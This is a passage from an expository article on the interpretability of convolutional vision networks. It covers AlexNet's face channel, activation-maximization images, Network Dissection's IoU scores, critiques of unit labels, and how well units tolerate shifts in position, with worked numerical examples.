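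The software can also calculate how the channel's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, which hints at which parts of a face matter. In a recorded demonstration described in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, Yosinski says that the channel "seems to respond to faces" and would respond more strongly to "darker eyes, and rosier lips". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects in the same article that such interpretations are subjective, because a complex model allows many explanations and people may choose the one they like. The channel's response to a cat on camera partly answers her objection, because it contradicts the interpretation that channel 151 detects only human faces.

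### Nine human faces and a cat

The nine training images that activated channel 151 most strongly all showed human faces. Anyone who saw only these images would have called it a human-face channel, and would name most units found by this method from their top images alone.

A rough calculation shows that the nine images are weak evidence about how the channel responds to cats. Yang and colleagues found faces in 17% of ImageNet's images, or about 220,000 of 1.3 million. ImageNet has five classes of domestic cat with about 1,300 training images each, or 6,500 in total. If the channel responded identically to human and cat faces, and to nothing else, each of the top nine images would be human with probability 220,000 / 226,500, or about 0.97. All nine would be human with probability 0.97⁹, or about 0.77, even though the channel had no preference for humans over cats.

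The same calculation gives a different result for dogs. The 118 breeds have about 153,000 training images. If dogs' faces activated the channel as strongly as human faces, the chance of nine human faces and no dogs would be below 1%. These figures are crude because many of the human faces are small or partly hidden, but accounting for that would make the chance even lower. Channel 151 is therefore unlikely to be a dog-face channel that also responds to people, though it would be natural to suspect this in a network that has to separate so many breeds.

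Channel 111, also in conv5, responded strongly to the cat in front of the camera. The nine images that activated it most all showed cats, which supports the label "cat". But a cat channel is less surprising than a face channel, because the network has classes for cats.

The top nine images for channel 2 were all dog faces. In the camera picture, the channel also responded in two places to flowers printed on a blanket, though none of the nine images contained a flower. The faces of people, lions and cats share a layout, so "face" still describes channel 151's observed responses. Dog faces and flowers are much harder to describe with one word. Researchers later called units that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

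The blanket was there by chance. A live camera has the advantage over a chosen set of test pictures that it can expose a channel to things nobody thought to test. But it is also unsystematic, and with a different blanket, researchers might have concluded that channel 2 detected only dogs.

### Drawing the image a channel responds to most

The nine synthetic images in the software come from activation maximization, which Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced in 2009 and Le and colleagues later used for their face neuron. Like training, the method uses backpropagation, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels of an image x to raise the activation aᵢ of the chosen unit.

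Without added constraints, this procedure produces images that activate the unit strongly but look like noise, with extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns. Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the fine patterns. In conv1, the five filters for the broadest stripes had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest had an average of 5.4. A conv2 filter that uses both kinds would need much larger weights for the fine ones, or their signal would be lost. During backpropagation, those larger weights multiply the gradient, so the procedure changes fine detail the most.

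The remedy is to make the image slightly more natural after every step. In symbols, the update is

x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

where η is the step size and r is an operation called a regularizer. Yosinski and colleagues used four. Because the network subtracts the average training image from its input, a pixel value of zero means an average pixel, not a black one.

| Regularizer | What it does to the image | What it suppresses |
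|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below one | A few extreme pixels |
| Gaussian blur | Blurs the image, for example every fourth step | Fine repeating patterns |
| Clipping by size | Sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero | Faint clutter around the main object |
| Clipping by contribution | Sets the pixels that matter least to the activation to zero | Clutter that doesn't help the unit |

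Finding a pixel's contribution exactly requires setting that pixel to zero and running the network again, which means 51,529 runs for an image of 227 by 227 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues approximated the contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient, adding up the three colours and ignoring the sign.

They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave recognisable images in different styles. The one they liked best used a decay of 0.0001, a mild blur every fourth step and no clipping, so two of the four regularizers played no part in most of the images they published. Because they chose the settings that gave recognisable images, the images' recognisability is weaker evidence about the network than it seems. Nautilus points out that without the regularizers, the procedure ends up producing static.

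### What the synthetic images add

The synthetic images still contain information that the photographs don't. Those for channel 111 have catlike fur and ears, and those for channel 2 have traces of flowers, which none of the nine photographs showed. In this case the synthetic images and the blanket agree, which is better evidence than either alone.

Synthetic images can also help to separate what drives a channel from what merely accompanies it, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) stresses. The top photographs for a collar channel will include people, most of them with their faces showing. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), a blog post about another network trained on ImageNet, shows a synthetic image for one channel in the fifth convolutional layer. It contains a fairly detailed collar, with a flesh-coloured blob above it where the face should be. The channel presumably depends on the collar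 and very little on the face. The post also found shoulders, about 50 channels out of 512 for dogs, and only one that was clearly for cats. It found no detailed faces, which may mean that the network had not learned them or that the method failed to draw them. Like the conclusions about channel 151, these counts are based on one look at the pictures.

Synthetic images are a poor way to discover that a face channel responds to several species. Erhan and colleagues had found that different random starting images usually lead to the same final picture, and a picture of a human face would not reveal that the channel also responds to lions. Nguyen and colleagues gave the human-and-lion channel as an example. To get more varied pictures, they took the 1,000 validation images that activated a unit most, clustered them, and started from the average of 15 images near the centre of each cluster. From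 conv3 upwards, this produced visibly different pictures for the same unit. But the starting points still come from the top 2% of images, so the method can miss a weaker response or a response to something rare.

Later experiments give more reason for caution about synthetic images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants studied images that strongly activate a channel and then picked which of two new photographs would also do so. Synthetic images helped them do much better than chance, but natural ones helped more. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that networks process synthetic images largely along different paths from photographs. They also altered a network so that all 512 channels of one layer produced nearly the same synthetic image, while its accuracy on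 photographs did not change. A synthetic face therefore shows only that such an image can activate channel 151. The cat and the lions are better evidence of what activates it in practice.

### How a face channel can grow without a face label

Yosinski and colleagues explain that the network learns to detect faces and text because they are "useful partial information for making a later classification decision". ImageNet has no face class, but a face in a photograph makes some classes more likely. Photographs in the bow tie, sunglasses and wig classes often show a person wearing the item, while those in the teapot and mushroom classes usually contain no people.

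The training rule shows how this could work. Let h be the activation of one conv5 unit, and suppose for simplicity that it feeds directly into the score of each class k with a weight vₖ. Let pₖ be the probability that the network gives to class k, and let tₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. If h rises slightly, the loss falls at the rate

push on h = Σₖ vₖ (tₖ − pₖ).

The sum runs over all the classes, and a positive push means that training will make the unit respond more strongly to this photograph.

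In an example with only the five classes above, the unit has a weight of 1 to bow tie, sunglasses and wig, and 0 to teapot and mushroom. For a photo of a man in a bow tie, the network gives the five classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order. Bow tie, the correct class, contributes 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. Sunglasses contributes −0.2 and wig −0.1, because a higher activation would raise those wrong answers too. Teapot and mushroom contribute nothing, so the total push is +0.4.

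That is the probability the network had wrongly assigned to teapot and mushroom. With equal weights, confusions among the three classes with people cancel out, and only confusions with the other classes remain. Training therefore doesn't reward the unit for telling a bow tie from a wig, only for responding to whatever the three kinds of photograph have in common.

The push then changes the unit's own filter. Each weight in the filter changes in proportion to the push multiplied by the input that the weight receives. Suppose that three of those inputs come from conv4 channels for mouths, bow shapes and spouts, each either on (1) or off (0), and that the unit is at least slightly active in all five photographs below. (If it were not, the rectifier would block the gradient.)

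| Photograph | Correct class | Push | Mouth | Bow shape | Spout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a bow tie | bow tie | +0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman in sunglasses | sunglasses | +0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man in a wig | wig | +0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teapot on a table | teapot | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Woman holding a teapot | teapot | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total change in the weight** | | | **+0.6** | **+0.4** | **−0.6** |

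The weight for mouths grows most, although no class is called "mouth" or "face". The photograph of the woman with the teapot reduces this weight, because her face raises the scores of the wrong classes, but the other three photographs increase it by more. If ImageNet had many more photographs of people holding teapots, the total change could turn negative and the unit would stop responding to mouths.

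The weights from the unit to the classes start out random, and training changes each in proportion to h × (tₖ − pₖ). If a filter happens to respond slightly more to faces than to other things, its weights to the classes with people tend to rise, which increases the push the next time a face appears. AlexNet has three fully connected layers between conv5 and the class scores, so the fixed vₖ is replaced by the rate at which the score of class k changes with h. This rate differs between photographs, but the push is still a sum over all the classes.

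If the explanation is right, channels should form for things that help with the task, even if other things are more common. Zhou and colleagues found evidence for this in their scene network by counting how many channels detected each kind of object. The counts had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in photographs of scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object is the single most informative clue. Almost every room has walls, so they barely help to identify one, whereas a bed is almost enough to identify a bedroom. A correlation across objects in a scene network doesn't prove that usefulness produced the face channel in an object network. Researchers tested that more directly from 2018 onwards, by switching off channels and blurring faces.

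The same arithmetic applies equally to anything else that tends to accompany people, which may be why these networks also have channels for shoulders and collars. It doesn't explain why the response to faces is concentrated in one channel. Every channel that responds a little to faces receives a similar push, so training could equally have spread the information over fifty of them. Yosinski and colleagues called the concentration surprising and left it for others to explain.

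## 2017 to 2023: scoring units as detectors

Yosinski and colleagues judged channel 151 by watching it, and the crowd workers who named channels in 2014 saw only sixty cut-outs for each. Neither method measured how closely a channel's response matches the thing people named it after. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced a score for this in *Network Dissection*, instead of relying on an observer. They treated the response of each channel (which they call a "unit") as a rough outline of something in a photograph, and measured how well it agreed with outlines that people had drawn.

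### From activations to outlines

The comparison requires photographs with labels for individual pixels. Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". A cat's head also counts as "head", so a high score for heads does not show whether a channel prefers people or animals. It also does not distinguish faces from the backs of heads.

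Bau and colleagues ran all of Broden through a network and set a threshold for each channel so that its activation exceeded the threshold in 0.5% of grid cells across all images. In AlexNet's conv5, which has 169 cells per channel, this averages slightly under one cell per image. They then enlarged each grid to the size of the image, interpolating between cells, and marked every pixel above the threshold.

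The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where M is the set of pixels that the channel marks in an image, L is the set that people labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images. In the small grid below, H is a cell that only people labelled "head", U is a cell that only the channel marked, and B is both.

```
.  .  H  H  .  .
.  .  B  B  U  .
.  .  B  B  U  .
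.  .  H  H  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

Four cells are in both sets and ten are in at least one, so the IoU is 4/10 = 0.4. Suppose the channel also marks five cells of a clock in a second image and misses a head that covers five cells in a third. The false alarm and the miss each add five cells to the union and none to the intersection, so the IoU over all three images falls to 4/(10 + 5 + 5) = 0.2.

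Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. This cutoff is stricter than it looks, because the threshold on activations limits how high the IoU can go. Suppose heads take up 2% of all pixels. If a channel marks 0.5% of pixels and all of them are on heads, it covers only a quarter of the head area, so its IoU is 0.25. A channel that marks the same number of pixels at random gets about 0.004. To reach 0.04, about 19% of the marked pixels must be on heads, about ten times the rate expected by chance. A channel that just passes is therefore clearly related to heads, even though about four-fifths of the pixels it marks are on something else.

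The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and Bau and colleagues found that moving it changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The threshold on activations matters more because it can change a channel's label. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied this threshold for a channel that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both was the colour brown. A label from Network Dissection thus describes a channel's strongest responses, as top-activating images do, although the score covers every place those responses occur.

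### Heads, hair and people

In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Bau and colleagues found a conv4 channel whose best-matching label was "head", though people who had looked at its top images called it "face". Another conv4 channel matched "muzzle", which people described as an animal face. In conv5, one channel matched "cat", but people called it "animal faces". That disagreement is relevant to channel 151 because the method keeps only the best-matching label, so a channel that responds to several species may be named after only one.

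Networks trained on scenes have such channels too. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show a conv5 channel for heads in the scene version of AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues found a channel for people in ResNet-152, a much deeper scene network. When they used that network's features to recognise what people in photographs were doing, the person channel was among the strongest contributors to the answers "gardening" and "fishing".

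Head channels also formed in networks trained without class labels. Bau and colleagues examined versions of AlexNet trained on other tasks. The best head channel had an IoU of 0.091 in the network trained on jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, 0.061 in the one trained to predict the sound that accompanies an image, and 0.056 in the one trained to add colour to grey photographs. These networks had few object detectors overall. Even without labels, the tasks still had to make heads useful in some way.

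Changing the task can change what a channel responds to. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on scenes and continued its training on ImageNet. About 53% of the conv5 channels kept their concept, but one channel's best label changed from "hair" to "dog" early in the retraining, and several others also became dog detectors. Many of ImageNet's classes are dogs, so this shift fits the explanation that channels form for whatever helps with the task.

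To check the automatic labels, the researchers asked crowd workers whether a phrase described most of 15 highlighted image patches. For the conv5 channels of the scene network that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In conv1, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The table counts the channels whose human-written labels the workers accepted and shows how the kinds of concept change with depth.

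| Layer | Channels | Colours | Textures | Parts | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| conv2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| conv3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| conv4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| conv5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

Detectors for parts, the category that includes heads, first appear in conv3, where the receptive field reaches 99 pixels. The share of channels that detect objects keeps rising, from 9% in conv2 to 45% in conv5.

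Bau and colleagues also tracked conv5 of the scene network during training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the network's 2.4 million training photographs. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors, so the appearance of detectors does not depend on a particular set of starting weights.

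### Mixing the channels

Bau and colleagues used their channel scores to test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. They treated conv5's 256 channels as axes, rotated the axes at random so that each new channel mixed all the old ones, and ran Network Dissection on the new channels.

A case with two channels shows what a rotation does. Let f be the activation of a face channel and w that of a wheel channel. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

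r₁ = (f + w)/√2 and r₂ = (f − w)/√2.

A face with f = 4 and w = 0 gives r₁ = 2.8 and r₂ = 2.8. A wheel with f = 0 and w = 4 gives r₁ = 2.8 and r₂ = −2.8. The new channel r₁ responds equally to faces and wheels, so it would not count as a face detector. But no information is lost, because (r₁ + r₂)/√2 equals f exactly.

The full rotation cut the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80% in the scene network, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If random directions were as meaningful as single channels, the rotated layer should have had about as many detectors as the original, but for different concepts. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a second scene collection with 365 categories, and the number fell in both.

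To check that a network can use the rotated layer, they also froze the convolutional layers of a scene network and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch, once with the original conv5 output and once with the rotated output. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original and 51.7% with the rotated. A network can therefore classify scenes about equally well whether or not its channels match concepts that people recognise.

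The result is strong evidence against the claim that any direction is as good as a single channel. It also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues believed it. For most concepts, the best rotated channel looked worse than the best original one, but heads were an exception. The top images for the best rotated head channel looked highly consistent, and its poorer match to heads showed only in its lower IoU across all of Broden. Someone comparing the two channels by eye could easily have concluded that they detected heads equally well.

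The experiment compares single channels only with random directions, so it does not show that single channels are the best ones. A search for a direction that responds to heads might find a better match than any single channel. Networks also differ in how closely their channels align with concepts. Bau and colleagues trained a scene network with batch normalization, a step that standardizes activations. It had markedly fewer detectors but slightly higher accuracy, at 50.5% compared with 50.0%. They suspect that standardizing lets the axes rotate more easily during training. On the website, they call interpretable units "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque.

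### The case against detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that the scores in use were misleading and that the hidden layers contain no object detectors. Some of them had earlier found true grandmother units in small networks that recall lists of words. Each of these units activated more for every word with a certain letter than for any word without it. In the 2020 paper, they looked for comparable units in AlexNet.

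They ran the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of most conv5 channels and more than half the units in the first two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7). They then measured how well each unit's activation separated the photographs of one ImageNet class from all the others, and the result depended heavily on which of three formulas they used.

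Precision is the share of images above some threshold that belong to the class:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms).

Following the 2014 crowd study, which required 75% of the top 60 cut-outs to fit a theme, Gale and colleagues set the threshold at the 60 most activating images. Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, uses average activations instead:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

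where μ_A is the unit's mean activation for images of class A and μ_rest is its mean for all other images. A CCMAS of 0.9 means that the class activates the unit 19 times as strongly as other images do on average. Informedness takes account of the images that the unit misses:

informedness = hits / (hits + misses) − false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections).

The first fraction is the hit rate, also called recall. The second is the false-positive rate, the share of images outside the class for which the unit's activation exceeds the threshold. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. Gale and colleagues used the threshold and class that gave the highest informedness.

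Precision and CCMAS often give conflicting scores for the same unit. For each layer, the table lists the unit with the highest precision and the unit with the highest CCMAS. Precision here is based on the top 100 images.

| Unit or channel | Precision | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|
| conv5, channel 0 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| conv5, channel 78 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| fc6, unit 1199 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| fc6, unit 582 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
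| fc7, unit 255 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| fc7, unit 31 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

CCMAS performs worst in this comparison. A unit that activates for only one photograph of a class gets a perfect CCMAS of 1 for that class. Many units also have almost the same CCMAS for two unrelated classes. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans.

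Unit 1199 of fc6 scores highly on both measures. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the data. The other 1,182 are spread across the unit's whole range of activations, and 72 do not activate it at all. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also more images of other things. The unit's informedness peaks at 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold that gives this score are not Monarchs.

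No other unit came close to being a grandmother unit. Another measure was the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from outside the class. The best unit, in fc7, reached 8% on Monarch photographs.

Gale and colleagues then checked some of Network Dissection's bus detectors on 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, including 300 of buses. Of the 25 channels that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in GoogLeNet, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, eight had no buses among their top 100 images. One of these eight had the highest bus IoU of the 25. This is a serious problem for the labels, because a channel can pass the test on Broden's photographs yet respond most strongly to something else in ImageNet's. The better bus channels did respond preferentially to buses. One in VGG-16, another deep network, had 53 buses in its top 100, when chance would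 give 0.3.

### What people saw in the synthetic images

The same researchers ran the first large test of whether people can make sense of images synthesized to activate individual units. They made 100 images for each unit with a version of activation maximization that uses a second network to keep the images realistic. More than 300 volunteers looked at panels of these images and said whether the images in each panel had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, which one.

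At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object in only 4.3% of conv5 channels (11 of 256). The share was 3.1% in fc6 and 59.3% among the output units, each of which stands for one class. The test therefore missed about 40% of the units whose meaning is known, so 4.3% is probably an underestimate for conv5.

The question was also narrow, because the instructions told volunteers to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, and the examples of a "yes" were whole things such as cars, fish and theatres. It is unclear how they would have treated a panel of heads or eyes. Network Dissection's workers had accepted descriptions for 194 of 256 conv5 channels in the scene network, but they saw patches of real photographs and could accept colours and textures. The two figures differ so much partly because they measure different things.

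Every volunteer saw dogs in the synthetic images for one of the 11 conv5 channels, and the photograph that activated that channel most showed a flat-coated retriever. But the channel's highest CCMAS was for the class "monitor".

### How often a good detector is wrong

The finding that over 99% of a unit's responses are wrong sounds damning, but it depends largely on how rare Monarchs are. Suppose a unit responds to 90% of the Monarch photographs and to only 1% of the others:

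- hits: 0.90 × 1,241 ≈ 1,117
- false alarms: 0.01 × 720,295 ≈ 7,203
- share of responses that are wrong: 7,203 / (1,117 + 7,203) ≈ 87%

Its informedness is 0.89, and in a test with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, 99% of its responses would be to Monarchs. Its false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.16% for even half of its responses to be correct on Gale and colleagues' images.

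(The figure of over 99% for unit 1199 also seems slightly too high. The 72 silent butterflies limit its hit rate to 94%, so an informedness of 0.82 allows a false-positive rate of at most 12%. The share of wrong responses is then at most 98.7%. This makes no difference to the argument.)

A unit that is usually wrong when it responds can still help the network. In the example, the unit is 90 times as likely to respond to a Monarch as to another image, so its response cuts the odds against a Monarch from 580 to 1 to about 6 to 1. If a second unit with the same rates also responds, and its errors are independent of the first unit's, the odds become 14 to 1 in favour. A layer with 4,096 units can therefore classify well even if no single unit is reliable.

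Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a unit might reasonably count as one if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Whether a unit meets this standard depends partly on how common the target is. Faces appear in about 17% of ImageNet's images, so if a unit responded to 90% of those images and 1% of the rest, about 95% of its responses would be to images with faces. If it responded to 18% of the rest instead, it would still have more hits than false alarms.

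The larger problem for face units is that Gale and colleagues scored every AlexNet unit on ImageNet's classes, which do not include "face". A perfect face detector would respond to all of the roughly 220,000 training images with faces and to no others. If all 1,300 photographs of grooms show a face, its hit rate for the groom class would be 100%, but 99.4% of its responses would count as false alarms because they are not to grooms. Its informedness for grooms would be 0.83, almost the same as unit 1199's for Monarchs, so it would look like another unit that fails to detect its class. The same applies to the dog channel, because each breed is a separate class and a response to any other breed counts as an error.

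The criticism therefore holds against both the claim that AlexNet's hidden units detect ImageNet classes and the practice of naming units from their top 60 images. The study did not score channel 151 on faces, so it does not show how well the channel detects them. That test requires images labeled for faces, which researchers began using for this purpose in 2021.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) later compared 18 ways of scoring a unit's label. They damaged labels that fitted a unit, either by deleting half of them at random or by adding as many false ones. A sound score should drop in both cases. IoU did, as did the ordinary correlation between activations and labels. Gale and colleagues' version of precision did not drop when there were extra labels. For example, if a unit responds only to cats and dogs, all its top images fit both "pet" and "animal",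 so both labels get the same precision.

Informedness has the opposite weakness when the concept is rare. If a unit perfectly detects a concept that appears in 0.1% of images and half the labels are deleted, its hit rate is still 100% and its false-positive rate rises only from 0 to 0.05%. Informedness falls from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This supports Network Dissection's choice of IoU but does not justify its cut-off of 0.04. The reliability of any score also depends on the images used to compute it, as the bus channels show.

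### How far people can trust pictures of units

Researchers still use pictures alongside scores, because someone has to suggest what a unit might respond to. Several experiments have measured how much people learn from the pictures. In the two-photograph test from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, participants picked the right photograph 82% of the time with synthetic images of a channel and 92% with natural images. Experts did no better than laypeople.

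These results are close to a best case, because one of the two photographs activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) describes a harder test, in which participants predicted how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no images of the unit, so they could have guessed much of what people seem to learn from a synthetic image.

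Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the two-photograph test on 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With natural images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

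For two of the networks, they then made the test slightly harder by using less extreme photographs, such as one that activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to guessing. This is a reason for caution about the nine human faces that activated channel 151 most, because people can use such images to recognise another extreme case but are much worse at using them to predict a unit's ordinary responses.

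Geirhos and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. A synthetic image shows roughly where a unit's activation is highest, but many different functions can peak at the same point. One unit might respond to all faces, and another only to faces that closely resemble the one in the synthetic image. Geirhos and colleagues proved that even someone who knows exactly which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, cannot in general tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

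Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether synthetic images for GoogLeNet's output units activate the earlier layers as photographs of the same class do. In the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic image and a photograph of its class differed about as much as those for photographs of two unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses about a unit and other methods to confirm them. This approach is also reasonable for the synthetic images of channel 151.

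*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even the earlier accuracies were inflated. It repeated the two-photograph test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what activates it. Participants should have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, presumably because the weakly activating examples still helped them rule out one of the photographs.

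Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new image, or to describe the feature in their own words. They tested six vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The features were directions in each network's activations, found by a method called a sparse autoencoder, rather than single units. Clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86, where random clicking would score 50. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though that network had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

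## 2018 to 2021: measuring tolerance of position

Convolution alone explains why a bright spot followed the face around channel 151's grid in the webcam test, but it does not ensure that a single unit tolerates movement. A face can move a long way inside a conv5 unit's 163-pixel receptive field, and the unit's weights vary across that field, so the unit might stop preferring faces when they are off centre.

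The two properties are in tension. If every unit responded equally strongly to a face anywhere in its receptive field, much of the grid would light up, and the spot would no longer show where the face was. A compact spot means that each unit's response weakens as the face moves away from the centre of its field. The unit's preferences can still stay the same, as in this invented example with two units.

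| | Face | Scrambled face | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units, pictures centred | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit A, pictures shifted 24 pixels | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit B, pictures shifted 24 pixels | 6 | 7 | 9 |

After the shift, unit A's response to the face is half as strong, but still five times as strong as its response to the clock. Unit B responds more strongly than unit A to the shifted face, so it would look more tolerant in a test that moved only a face, but at this position it responds best to the clock.

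### Shapes moved across a receptive field

Pospisil and colleagues looked for this difference in AlexNet, using a method from monkey experiments. They borrowed 51 simple closed shapes from earlier recordings in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual system. With up to eight rotations of each shape, they had 362 white-on-black pictures. The largest shape was 32 pixels wide, so every shape fitted inside a conv2 unit's receptive field with room to shift it. They moved each picture sideways in two-pixel steps across 100 pixels and recorded each unit's response at every position. These responses are weighted sums before the rectifier, so they can be negative.

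They correlated a unit's 362 responses at each position with its 362 responses at the centre. A correlation of 1 means that the unit has the same relative preferences at both places, and 0 means that its preferences at the two places are unrelated. The position-correlation function gives this correlation at each distance from the centre. They plotted it alongside the overall strength of the response, measured as the square root of the summed squared responses. Unit B's problem would show up as a strong response with a low correlation.

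Channel 113 of conv2 (conv2-113) has such a gap. It responds best to lines at one orientation and to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the correlation was near zero. The largest shapes extend partly outside the 51-pixel receptive field at that distance, which may explain some of the change.

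To summarise a unit in one number, Pospisil and colleagues defined a translation-invariance score:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the list of the unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, Cov is the covariance, SD is the standard deviation, and both sums run over all pairs of different positions. They used only positions at which the whole set of shapes lay inside the receptive field. With just two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation.

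With more than two positions, TI gives less weight to positions where the unit hardly responds. Suppose the responses have standard deviations of 10, 10 and 1 at three positions. The responses at the first two positions have a correlation of 0.9, and those at the third are uncorrelated with both. The average correlation is 0.9/3 = 0.3, but TI is 0.9 × 100 / (100 + 10 + 10) = 0.75.

If a shift multiplies all of a unit's responses by the same positive number, TI stays at 1, so Unit A would get a perfect score even though its response halved. The score measures whether a unit's preferences stay the same after a shift. This is weaker than strict invariance to position, which requires the response itself to stay the same. A unit with a perfect score could still miss every off-centre face if its threshold for "face" were based on its responses to centred faces.

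| Channel or unit | Natural images that drive it most | TI |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | Lines at one orientation | 0.70 |
| Conv3-156 | Lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws | 0.79 |
| Conv4-203 | Vehicle wheels | 0.77 |
| Conv5-144 | Wolves' ears and steeples | 0.89 |
| Conv5-161 | Rounded tops of white dogs' heads | 0.85 |
| FC7-3591 | Starfish and upright ears like a rabbit's | 0.89 |

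Conv5-161 is the most interesting of these for face detection. It responded most strongly to the heads of white dogs, with some contribution from the eyes, and the part of a human face below the eyebrows suppressed it most. Channel 151 responds to both human and animal faces, but Conv5-161 shows that a conv5 channel can respond to animal faces without responding to human ones. The researchers measured Conv5-161's score of 0.85 with plain white shapes, so it does not show that the channel tolerates shifts in the position of a dog's head.

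The examples in the table were chosen for their resemblance to V4 cells, so the scores of whole layers are better evidence of how tolerance changes with depth. Those scores rose steadily from conv2 to the fully connected layers. The test was also harder for deeper units, because a 32-pixel shape can move only about 19 pixels within a conv2 unit's receptive field but the full 100 pixels within a conv5 unit's.

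For comparison, Pospisil and colleagues calculated the same score for 39 V4 neurons from an earlier study. The median score roughly matched or exceeded the neurons' median only in conv5 and the three fully connected layers. The comparison is uneven because the earlier study tested each neuron with at most 56 shapes at three to five positions, and the neurons' responses varied from trial to trial. Correcting for that variation raised the neurons' scores only modestly. The best neuron scored 0.97, higher than any unit in the table.

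The scores were much lower in the copy of AlexNet with random starting weights, so most of the tolerance comes from training. A preliminary analysis suggests one way this could happen. Units whose weights varied less from place to place within the filter tended to score higher, though the relationship was weaker in the higher layers. If a conv5 filter has similar weights for "eye" in all nine of its cells, its response depends less on which cell the eye falls in.

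Scores for sideways and vertical shifts had a correlation of 0.79, so the sideways results were also representative of vertical ones. The results make tolerance plausible for a face channel, because many conv5 units keep their preferences for simple shapes when the shapes shift a long way. But they don't establish it, because the shapes were silhouettes on a black background, without eyes, a mouth or a scene behind them.

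### One pixel and a different answer

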